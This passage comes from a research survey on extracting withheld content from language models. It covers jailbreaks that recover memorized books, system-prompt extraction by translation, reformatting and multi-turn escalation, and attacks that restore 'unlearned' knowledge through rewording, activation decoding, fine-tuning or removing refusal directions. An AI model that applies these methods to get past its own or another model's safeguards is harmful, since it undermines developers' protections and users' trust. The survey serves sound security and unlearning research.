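To score the output, Ahmed and colleagues looked for runs of words that appeared in the same order in the output and the book. They joined runs separated by no more than two words and discarded any result shorter than 20 words. Next they joined neighboring blocks up to ten words apart and discarded everything shorter than 100 words. The final score was

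near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the book

For example, if the output contained a 300-word block and a separate 60-word block from a 1,000-word story, the recall would be 30%, because the 60-word block would be too short to count. Requiring long blocks excludes phrases that match by chance. The score also leaves out genuine passages that appear out of order, so it is more likely to understate extraction than to exaggerate it.

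The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

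These figures are not a ranking of how much each model memorized, because each comes from a single run and the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model to get as much text as they could.

*Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. The researchers tried 13 books in all and chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, but most runs recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was again the exception and recovered at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the models got past the first phase with *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel. Every model also failed on the control, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.

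A low score can mean that the model refused to continue or that it continued with different text. GPT-4.1 recited *Harry Potter* until the end of the first chapter and then refused. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, so the model had memorized more than the first attempt showed. On *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote its own scenes with the book's characters and scored 0%. It may not have memorized the book, or the opening may not have been enough to make it recite the text.

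Extracting memorized text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 began with a jailbreak to get past their refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not refuse at the start, so no jailbreak was required. However, a filter against reciting copyrighted material sometimes stopped Gemini's replies until the researchers changed their settings and wording, and Grok refused partway through *1984*.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By November 29, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, although the paper does not attribute this to the disclosure. On December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, published three months later, also used models from 2025 or earlier, so neither paper shows how well newer models prevent the extraction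 of memorized books.

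## How does a hidden system prompt leak?

An application has to supply its system prompt with every query. A shop's assistant, for example, can't follow an instruction to recommend the house brand unless that instruction is in its context window. Developers therefore can't leave the prompt out, as they could in principle keep *Harry Potter* out of a model's weights by training a new model without the book. Differential privacy during training doesn't protect the prompt either, because the prompt isn't a training record. A privacy guarantee would have to cover the tokens in the context window.

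Copying a system prompt is also easier for a model than recalling a page memorized in training. The prompt is already in the model's input, and people routinely use models to copy, translate and summarize input text.

### Copied, paraphrased and inferred prompts

A prompt can leak word for word, nearly word for word, or only in meaning. Nayan and colleagues count all three as leakage and point out that an attacker may piece a prompt together from several replies.

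A defense that stops exact copying can still let much of the meaning through. Nayan and colleagues tested a filter that deletes any part of the system prompt from the model's replies. Against the PLeak attack on Llama 3.2, the filter reduced exact recovery from 92% of prompts to 3%. The similarity in meaning between the recovered text and the real prompt fell much less, from 0.99 to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match, so counting only exact copies would overstate the filter's protection.

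An observer may learn a system prompt's rules without seeing any of its text. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a nonprofit security foundation's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, warns that attackers can almost certainly work out many of a prompt's restrictions just by using the application. For example, a customer who asks the shop's assistant to compare twenty pairs of products and gets the house brand every time has learned the rule to favor that brand.

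OWASP gives no measurements of how well observers can infer hidden instructions from a model's output, but the reasoning is hard to dispute. An instruction is only useful if it affects the output, and that effect is evidence of the instruction. However, this kind of inference doesn't recover the exact wording, and it misses any rule that the observer's questions never trigger.

### How attackers get at the text

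Most extraction attacks try to disguise disclosure as another task. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested 363 models by putting a random 16-character code in their system prompts and telling them never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code. Requests to rewrite the instructions by translating, paraphrasing, localizing or reformatting them produced 239 of the 296 successes. However, the agent tried translation first and moved on from each model once it leaked, so the count partly reflects the order of the attempts.

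Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, better isolate the effect of rewriting. They started with 80 system prompts containing sensitive details and kept the 46 that models consistently refused to reveal when asked directly. After checking which formats each model could produce, they requested the same content in 13 formats.

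The most effective formats left the words readable. With two common configuration-file formats, the leak rate ranged from 50% to 96% depending on the model, compared with 0% to 20% for Morse code. The researchers conclude that models treat the request as a harmless formatting task. Small changes in wording, such as adding a single word to a request, could also raise the leak rate substantially.

Other attacks change where the secret appears. In 22 of Serpa and colleagues' successful attacks, the model put the code outside the ordinary text of its reply, such as in a hidden comment, a block of working notes or a file.

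An attacker can also spread the attack over a conversation, for example by getting the model to agree to small requests before asking for the system prompt. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites older tests in which leak rates rose from 17.7% to 86.2% over several turns.

Automated attacks such as PLeak replace the human's trial and error with a search. Another, LeakAgent, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model.

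Finally, an attacker may be able to check guesses about a hidden prompt. Serpa and colleagues compared how 12 models echoed or refused short fragments of text. None of the 342 conversations produced the code, but the behavior of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro could let an attacker test guesses about it. An attacker learns at most one bit per query from a yes-or-no signal like this, but can send many queries.

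A model can reveal its system prompt even when explicitly told to keep it secret. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They found that as the model begins its reply, attention shifts away from the secrecy instruction and toward the attacker's request, and that this shift is closely associated with successful attacks. The finding is consistent with how the model receives the secrecy instruction, which is as text in the same context window as the user's message.

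### Measured leak rates

The most widely quoted leak rate comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025). They tested custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers configure and share through OpenAI's store. Yang and colleagues also attacked live applications. In the other three studies in the table, researchers attacked models directly, with prompts they had chosen.

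| Study | Target | What counted as a leak | Leak rate without added defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | Custom GPTs, with one extraction prompt | A yes-or-no mark for each app | 92.2% or 92.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 live apps on six platforms | The developer confirmed it, or consistent content appeared in at least 7 of 10 tries and two researchers agreed | 81.0% to 93.5%, depending on the platform |
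| Sahu and colleagues | Seven models, with prompts they refused to reveal directly | A judge model found any part of the prompt, including paraphrases | 50% to 96% for two configuration-file formats |
| Nayan and colleagues | Four small open models, with two automated attacks | The attacker recovered the whole prompt exactly | 73% to 95% |
| Serpa and colleagues | 363 models | The exact code appeared in at least one reply | 296 models leaked, 50 did not, 17 were untestable |

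People usually quote the first result as 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs, the figure in the abstract. The body of the paper gives 92.9%, and its counts by category add up to 4,318 leaks among roughly 4,650 apps. The total is smaller than 14,904 because the researchers used only 200 apps from each of two categories. The apps date from November 2023 to January 2024, and those whose underlying model the researchers could identify ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. The result is good evidence that early custom GPTs leaked easily, but we can infer little from it about applications built today.

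Yang and colleagues provide better evidence about deployed products. They sent each query ten times, which made them less likely to mistake an invented prompt for a real one, and found leaks in 1,064 of the 1,200 apps. About 52% of the leaking apps had instructions to keep the prompt secret. Such instructions therefore often fail, but they may still prevent some leaks. Measuring how much they help would require knowing how many of the 136 apps that didn't leak also had them.

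The results from Sahu and colleagues and from Nayan and colleagues apply mainly to older or smaller models. Sahu and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and deliberately left out models that reason at length before answering. The percentages for three of their seven models are based on 29 to 34 prompts instead of 46. Nayan and colleagues included GPT-2 among their targets and took their secret prompts from a public collection. When they added a detector that screens queries for signs of extraction, exact recovery fell to 0–1%. They did not test attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

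Serpa and colleagues' study is the most informative about current models, but its title overstates the problem for the best of them. Its 363 models came from OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies, and included old models and niche ones built for roleplay. The 50 that did not reveal the code included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Late in the study, about 2,700 further conversations, mostly with models that had not yet revealed the code, yielded only one more code.

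This may result from training models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. But the improvement isn't steady. GPT-5 didn't reveal the code, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did.

The study also counted a single leak as a failure, however many attempts it took, so the result doesn't show how often a model would leak. Because a random code has no meaning, a model might protect it less carefully than a string that the prompt describes as a bank password. A model might also guard the code but freely describe the rest of its instructions, and an exact-match test would count that as a successful defense. None of the five studies measured how much an observer can infer from an application's ordinary behavior, so even a leak rate of zero would not mean that the instructions were secret.

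### What a leak costs, and what to keep out of the prompt

For many developers, the prompt is the product. Every leaked prompt that Yang and colleagues examined contained task instructions and operating rules that would help a competitor copy the application. Smaller shares exposed more than that:

- 5.1% revealed workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools.
- 4.7% revealed private documents or other material from the application's knowledge base.
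- 2.9% revealed personal details of the developer, in some cases a home address.
- 1.6% revealed access secrets. One popular travel-planning app had the key to its map service in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service in the developer's name.
- 0.8% revealed internal rules, mostly for resisting jailbreaks and similar attacks, which would help an attacker design around them.

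A leaked prompt can also lead to a more serious attack. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in the coding agent Windsurf through which attackers could use information from the prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files. All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports, and Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. Attackers often don't need to extract a prompt themselves, because public collections on GitHub already contain the extracted prompts of more than 30 AI products, according to Serpa and colleagues.

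OWASP advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret. Its 2025 guidance argues that the real risk lies in what developers put in the prompt or rely on it to enforce, rather than in disclosure itself. It recommends keeping passwords and keys in systems the model can't access directly and using ordinary software to control permissions. OWASP gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt sets a $5,000 daily transaction limit. If only the prompt enforces the limit, a customer can exceed it by persuading the model to ignore it. Enforcing the limit in the bank's payment software prevents this, and a leaked prompt then reveals only the amount of the limit.

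The current version of the list keeps and extends this position. OWASP published it on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, and says it draws on thousands of real-world incidents (OWASP, 2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that "System Prompt Leakage" has become "Hidden Context Exposure" and moved from seventh place to eighth. The new entry covers everything the application adds to the context window that the user can't see, including retrieved documents and tool descriptions. SecureFlag, a security training company, says the entry applies whether an attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs this material, and advises developers to assume that it can be discovered.

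This is sound advice for keys and access rules, and Serpa and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own results. But it doesn't help the many developers who want to keep competitors from reading their instructions. Only 1.6% of the leaked prompts in Yang and colleagues' study contained access secrets, while all of them contained the application's logic. A developer can move some of that logic into ordinary code, but the model still needs the rest in its input. Better training and more careful wording can make the rest harder to extract, but they can't guarantee that it stays hidden. The alternative is to write a prompt that can safely be public, like the ones Anthropic publishes for Claude.

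## Does unlearning delete knowledge or hide it?

Unlike a system prompt, knowledge in a model's weights can in principle be removed. Exact unlearning usually does this by retraining from scratch without the forget set. *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a version that trains on separate portions of the data, merges the results, and later discards whatever came from the affected portion. Most of the methods that researchers have attacked are approximate. They train the existing model further and offer no guarantee about what remains.

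### What the losses require

Gradient ascent, one of the earliest methods, runs ordinary training in reverse. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its loss as

loss = average of log p(x) over the forget set

where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x. Training reduces the loss, so the forget-set text becomes less and less likely. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text, and this can damage unrelated abilities. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead. It also covers only the wording in the forget set, so the same fact may survive in other words.

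Negative preference optimization (NPO) is DPO with the preferred reply left out. Its loss is

loss = −(2/β) · log σ( −β log[p(x) / q(x)] )

averaged over the forget set, where q is the model before unlearning. Each update pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of 2σ(β log[p(x)/q(x)]). As in DPO, the weight shrinks as training succeeds, here from 1 to about 0.013 by the time β log[p(x)/q(x)] reaches −5. This makes NPO gentler on the rest of the model. But a model can meet the objective just by making the listed answers much less likely than they were.

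RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations. For each token t in the forget-set text, it adds up

‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where h(t) is the activation at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its size. Reducing this sum replaces the model's normal activations on the topic with noise. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. The loss never mentions the answers, so a model could satisfy it by learning to recognize the topic and scramble its own processing, while the weights that store the facts stay as they were.

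A low value of any of these losses can therefore result from either deletion or suppression, so researchers have to attack the model to find out which. They can reword the prompt, read the activations or retrain the weights.

### Rewording the prompt

Early work showed that deleting a fact under one wording may leave it available under another. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) edited single facts out of older models such as GPT-J. They counted an attack as successful if the answer appeared among 20 guesses, because narrowing a phone number to 20 candidates already compromises privacy. Automatically rephrased prompts recovered the facts 29% of the time, and training the edit on many paraphrases didn't help.

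Reminding the model of related facts can also recover unlearned answers. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested seven methods on 40 questions about invented authors from TOFU. One attack put two other correct question-and-answer pairs about the same author before the question. Another spread the reminders over several turns, which undid SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model q. The paper calls this second attack "relearning", but it doesn't change the weights.

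*REBEL* automates the search for better prompts. An attacking model rewrites a question that the unlearned model fails to answer correctly, and a judge model scores how much of the hidden answer each reply reveals. The next round starts from the best rewrites. Over five rounds, the attack can try up to 4,220 prompts per question. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability of the correct option, and the attack succeeds once that option is the most likely.

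The paper applied this search to models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO. It used 400 TOFU questions and 100 biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

| Measure | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy on WMDP biology | 27% | 25% |
| Success of *REBEL* on WMDP biology | 60% | 33% |
| Success of *REBEL* on TOFU | 36% | 60% |

On WMDP, NPO and SimNPO scored almost the same on the usual measure, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their relearning curves also had similar shapes over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on a little of the forgotten material. Yet adversarial prompting succeeded nearly twice as often on NPO. On TOFU, it succeeded more often on SimNPO, even though SimNPO had reduced the probability of the correct answers to 6%, compared with 29% for NPO. Neither method is safer in general, and the standard scores did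 not predict which would leak more.

The 60% and 33% success rates probably overstate how much knowledge survived. The attacking model is given the hidden answer and told not to put it in the prompt, but one published prompt includes the answer, Karachi. (The model under attack had already given that answer when asked plainly.) With four options and thousands of rewrites, some prompts will also produce the right option by chance, and at least one published rewrite is a different question from the original. Running the same search on a model that never learned the material would show how much these effects raise the success rates, but the paper has no such control.

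*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) ran similar attacks on four methods that had done very well on Forget Quality, which measures how closely a model behaves like one trained without the forget set. The attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. These rates are much higher than *REBEL*'s, but Gupta and colleagues used a looser criterion. They counted any reply with a leakage score above 0.2 as a success, while *REBEL*'s judge treated replies around 0.8 as not leaked. The test also covered only 40 questions about two authors, and when people checked ten of the verdicts, they agreed with seven. Asking the plain questions in seven other languages recovered only 2.95% of the answers, so an unusual input is not enough by itself to bring them back.

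### Reading the activations

Someone with access to a model's weights can look for an answer in its intermediate layers. Patil and colleagues converted the activations at these layers directly into token probabilities and found the "deleted" answer among 20 candidates 38% of the time. Extending the deletion edit to those layers cut the rate to 2.4%.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how a model can contain an answer that is absent from its replies. The model's last step turns activations into a score for each token, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Moving the activations in a direction that raises every score equally therefore doesn't change the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that a model can hold any amount of information along such a direction without revealing any of it in its output.

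To test whether real unlearned models still hold information from the forget set (the data they were meant to unlearn), researchers trained a separate decoder for each layer on 80% of that set and tested it on the other 20%. When asked about a celebrity party, a model unlearned with NPO gave the year as 2004, but a decoder reading an earlier layer gave the correct answer, 2005. Across three benchmarks, the decoders generally recovered more than the models' own replies revealed. They also recovered a good deal from models unlearned with RMU, which had looked safe under simpler probes that could only choose between multiple-choice options, not write free text as the decoders do.

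A decoder trained on most of the forget set can also learn what typical answers look like and guess well. The fairest baseline would be the same decoder trained on a model that never saw the data.

### Retraining the weights

In a relearning attack, the attacker briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model. If the fine-tuning data includes the forgotten facts and the model then answers correctly, it may have kept the knowledge all along or just learned it from the new data, as any model could.

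If an unlearned model is fine-tuned on everyday instructions unrelated to the forgotten topic and starts answering questions about that topic, the new examples can't have supplied the answers, so the model must have retained them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a finding by Łucki and colleagues that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples was enough to restore most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had targeted.

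The evidence from Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, is more mixed. They made models unlearn facts about celebrities, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 general instructions from Alpaca. Before the fine-tuning, every model scored 0% on the tested facts. Afterwards, Llama 3.2 models unlearned with six standard methods scored between 14% and 33%, which they count as recovery. But random guessing would score about 33%, so these models may just have gone back to guessing. A Qwen 2.5 model unlearned with gradient ascent reached 64%, which guessing can't easily explain.

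Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided the ambiguity another way, by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, neither of which could be inferred from the other. They fine-tuned the model on the first group and tested it on the second. For information learned in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, so the methods they tested had left most of that information in the weights. Their results also suggest that testing a method on facts added by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning makes it look more robust than it is. Researchers usually teach models TOFU's invented authors this way, so success on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

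A third option is to compare relearning speeds. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on part of the *Harry Potter* text and measured how well they predicted the rest. Ten steps reversed NPO's unlearning, while a model trained without the books improved much more slowly. The difference suggests that NPO had left some knowledge of the books in the model.

Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the forgotten answers. After unlearning, the neurons that promoted an answer had mostly kept their influence, while others suppressed it more strongly. Further training can disturb the suppressing neurons and bring the answer back, which would explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse.

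Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based on the directions in which activations vary most across the forget set. These dominant directions carry features that many texts share. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU mostly change activations along them, and fine-tuning on related text restores them quickly. In a simplified linear model of training,

share recovered after T steps ≈ 1 − exp(−c · v · T)

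where v is the variance along a direction and c is a constant. If c · v is 0.1, fifty steps recover 99% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same fifty steps recover only 5%.

### How exact unlearning can leak

Retraining without the forget set leaves nothing in the new model to recover, but people who downloaded the old model can keep their copies, and people who queried it may have saved its token probabilities. Wu and colleagues show that comparing the two models reveals more about the removed data than the old model alone.

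Their attacker knows the first half of a deleted record, such as a patient's name and date of birth, and wants the rest. For each possible next token, the attack computes

log score = log p(after) + w · [log p(before) − log p(after)]

with w greater than 1, which exaggerates whatever the deletion changed. Suppose one token's probability was 20% before the deletion and 10% after it, while another stayed at 30%. With w = 2, the first token scores 0.4 and the second 0.3, so the attack picks the token that the deleted record had made more likely. A filter excludes tokens that the old model considered extremely improbable, which keeps the text coherent.

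The researchers tested this on two small models and three benchmarks. With Phi-1.5 on MUSE, a benchmark of news and books, the old model alone completed 10.1% of the deleted passages exactly and the new model alone completed 0.4%, while the comparison completed 22.4%. The gain for Llama 2 7B on the same benchmark was smaller, from 38.4% to 43.8%. The models learned the records in fine-tuning, and the researchers repeated only that stage without the forget set, so the result may differ for data learned in pretraining.

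The attack shows that a deletion request can draw attention to a record when the model is available from both before and after the deletion. It doesn't show that exact unlearning fails to remove the record from the new model. A company that has never released its model's weights or token probabilities is much less exposed to this attack.

### Refusals that reveal the question

A model can also reveal what it was supposed to forget by refusing to discuss it. If a clinical assistant answers most questions about a patient but refuses those about HIV treatment, the refusals suggest that HIV treatment is what it was meant to forget. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack based on such refusals that needs only the model's text replies and examples of questions it should still answer.

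The attack takes names and question templates from those examples and combines them into new questions. It then looks for refusals, using more queries on the names and templates that look most promising. Once it identifies a name, it puts that name into every template and keeps the questions the model refuses.

Au and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on three models and three benchmarks. In the main experiments, where each model had forgotten facts about one person or one pair, the attack identified the right target every time. On TOFU, it used 5,000 queries out of more than 800,000 possible combinations. Across the benchmarks, it recovered 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, but only 58% to 68% of the questions it produced were correct. A judge model counted a question as recovered if it covered the same topic, even if the wording differed.

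Suppressing the answers more thoroughly did not stop the attack from recovering the questions. On one benchmark, models unlearned with NPO gave replies that did not overlap with the correct answers at all, yet the attack recovered 96% of the forgotten questions. A method that makes a model refuse conspicuously can therefore pass the usual tests and still expose the deletion request. The attack needs the target to also appear in material the model still discusses, because that is where it gets the target's name.

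### Methods designed to resist relearning

Several recent methods try to make unlearning survive further training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) searches for weights that keep the unlearning loss low even after the worst-case small change to them, which simulates an attacker's first updates. Xiao and colleagues' minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the loss, so that unlearning acts on directions that fine-tuning restores slowly. An earlier method, CIR, does something similar to the weight updates.

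Xiao and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 3.1 8B using Deeb and Roger's test, which fine-tunes the model on 80% of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. The table gives the average probability of the correct option on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6%, and random guessing would score 25%. "MLP Breaking" is an unlearning loss that pushes some of a model's internal outputs away from their original direction.

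| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% |
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% |

The standard methods lost almost everything they had gained, while the best combinations held up well. Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited, but SAM combined with CIR did better than MCU here. MCU did better on the biology questions, scoring 26.4% compared with 31.4% for SAM with CIR (lower is better).

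To target their own defense, they also fine-tuned the unlearned model until its activations matched the original's. This brought the model unlearned with gradient ascent back to 58.6% but raised the MCU model only from 25.8% to 28.7%. Anyone who has the original model has no need to attack the unlearned one, so this is a stress test rather than a likely threat. On these questions, the attack was also less effective against MCU than ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers did not test MCU against jailbreaks.

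*RepSelect* (2026) also reports that an attack using knowledge of the defense recovered less than plain fine-tuning in every setting. The paper concludes that knowing the defense gives an attacker no advantage. A more cautious reading is that this attack was poor and a better one might exist.

Other defenses slow recovery without preventing it. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, which trains decoders to extract the forgotten text from the model's activations and trains the model to make them fail. With PARS, the score for reciting forgotten MUSE news articles rose from 0.9 after unlearning to 26.8 after 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set. With NPO and SAM, it rose from 0 to 41.3, and the original model scored 56.3. On TOFU, PARS did no better than plain NPO after relearning. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a stage to existing methods and reports less recovery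 after both related and unrelated fine-tuning. *BLADE* (2026) resisted rephrased questions, jailbreaks and optimized prompts, but was weaker when the attacker could fine-tune on the forgotten data.

The strongest result comes from planning for deletion before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* builds models with components called sinks, which developers can switch off to remove what the model learned from particular data. With the *Harry Potter* sink off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model retrained without them, and adversarial prompts recovered no more from it than from the retrained model. Developers would presumably have to delete the sink from any copy they release, since anyone with the weights could otherwise switch it back on. Like filtering data out before pretraining, this can't help with models that already exist.

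## Do the four attacks exploit the same weakness?

All four attacks follow a similar course. A model withholds something, and an attacker changes the input or the weights until the model produces it. An argument that they have a common cause would run as follows:

1. The output, or whatever the model needs to produce it, is still available to the model.
2. Training or instructions have changed only when the model expresses it.
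3. That change covers some inputs and misses others.
4. Therefore other inputs, or small edits to the weights, bring the output back.

The premises don't quite support the conclusion. Gaps in coverage explain why a different prompt might work, but a small edit to the weights works only if the suppression also depends on a small or fragile part of the model. Even if every step held for all four attacks, the suppression could work differently in each, so a repair for one might not help against the others.

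### Stored records and composed answers

A system prompt is always available to the model, because the application supplies it with every query. Training text is available only if the model memorized it. Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of the first *Harry Potter* book but almost none of *Sandman Slim*, so no attack could make it recite all of *Sandman Slim*. Whether unlearned knowledge is still available to the model is disputed, unless developers retrained the model without the forget set.

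Refused answers are harder to classify because a model can produce them in two ways. It may recall something it learned from particular training examples, such as a date or a passage, or it may use ordinary facts and general skills to compose an answer that appeared nowhere in its training data.

The tutoring model refuses to give final answers to homework sums. If a pupil gets it to answer 347 × 28 anyway, it probably calculates 9,716 rather than recalling it. A developer could delete every training document that contains the number 9,716, retrain the model from scratch, and get the same reply. To prevent that reply for good, the developer would have to remove the model's ability to multiply, which it needs for everything else it does as a tutor.

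"Available" therefore has two meanings in the common-cause argument. A developer who finds every copy of a stored record can in principle leave it out of the training data. An answer that the model composes has no particular source to leave out, and its ingredients are often harmless and useful. An attacker may also be able to request those ingredients separately and assemble the answer elsewhere.

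The same distinction applies to tests of unlearning. If a prompt supplies related facts and the model answers correctly, the model may have recalled the supposedly forgotten answer or worked it out from the prompt. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* dropped the automated attack PAIR because the prompts it generated often included clues or parts of the answer.

An attack can recover an unlearned fact or a refused answer in many different wordings, but to recover a memorized passage it must produce the exact text. An attack that gets past a model's refusal to recite a book still fails if the model then writes its own version of the scene, as GPT-4.1 did with *A Game of Thrones*.

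### Unlearning and refusal training on the same questions

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested unlearning and refusal training against the same attacks. They compared three protected versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model: the published RMU version, one they trained with NPO plus a term to preserve other knowledge, and one they trained with DPO to refuse. They tested each version on the 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology in WMDP.

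To train the DPO version, the researchers had an OpenAI model write questions from WMDP's source documents, then taught Zephyr to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. This version therefore learned to refuse questions on the same topic that the other two were supposed to forget. When scoring the models, the researchers took each model's answer to be whichever of the four options it gave the highest probability, even if it would have written a refusal or nonsense. They had white-box access throughout.

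The unprotected model answered 64.4% of the questions correctly, and guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy after each attack.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing activation directions | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Removing selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
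| Adding an optimized prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

The ten fine-tuning examples came from general biology and did not overlap with the hazardous material, so they can't have taught the models the answers. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely.

The researchers removed directions by averaging the difference between the protected and original models' activations on hazardous questions at each layer, then deleting that difference as the model ran. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusals in a very similar way, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) confirmed that effect in four models. An attacker doesn't need the original model to find the directions. When the researchers estimated them from the protected model alone, using ordinary text or general test questions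 for contrast, accuracy still reached 54.6% for RMU, 49.4% for NPO and 56.1% for DPO. Only RMU's accuracy was lower than when they used the original model too.

The selected weights made up 0.9% of the RMU model, 2.0% of the NPO model and 2.4% of the DPO model. Removing them raised accuracy by at least ten points in each case, so the suppression depended on a small part of the network, as the common-cause argument requires.

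Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training. Their results support the narrower conclusion that both left much of the tested knowledge in the weights and that the same kinds of attack recovered it from both. The three models also differed in important ways.

Knowledge was easiest to read from the DPO model's intermediate layers. The paper's text gives an accuracy of 56%, but its tables give 48.2%, or 50.7% when the questions use the model's usual chat format. All three figures are well above those for RMU and NPO, so the two unlearning methods changed the model's internal processing more than refusal training did.

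NPO and DPO were more alike in other respects. RMU had edited three early layers, and removing the directions in those layers restored everything. For NPO and DPO, removing the direction at any single layer raised accuracy to at most 38%, which suggests that their suppression was spread more widely.

NPO also held up better than DPO against every attack in the table. General damage to the model doesn't easily explain this, because the DPO model lost more general knowledge. On MMLU, the unprotected model scored 58.1%, the NPO model 52.1% and the DPO model 49.7%. The researchers see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO's results, but the knowledge was still far from deleted, since accuracy was 52.7% after ten harmless examples.

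This experiment may also have made unlearning and refusal training look more alike than they are in practice. The DPO model learned to refuse questions on one topic, whereas developers train commercial models to refuse many kinds of request. Multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, so the experiment is good evidence about facts that a model refuses to state, but little evidence about refused answers that it would have to compose.

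### Which inputs the suppression misses

Łucki and colleagues also found a simple example of incomplete coverage. Chat software normally wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. A DPO model trained only on questions with these markers scored 28.7% on questions with markers and 46.8% on questions without them. Another version, trained only without markers, scored 26.2% without them and 38.2% with them. The questions were the same, and nobody had optimized anything against the model. The researchers used markers in half of the training data for their final version.

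Some unlearned models have similar gaps. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with prompts alone, rewording questions, translating them or putting irrelevant text before them. Some Hindi filler text raised the accuracy of a Zephyr model unlearned with ELM to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. It had no comparable effect on the other methods, including RMU. Classifiers trained on the RMU model's activations also found no meaningful information about the answers.

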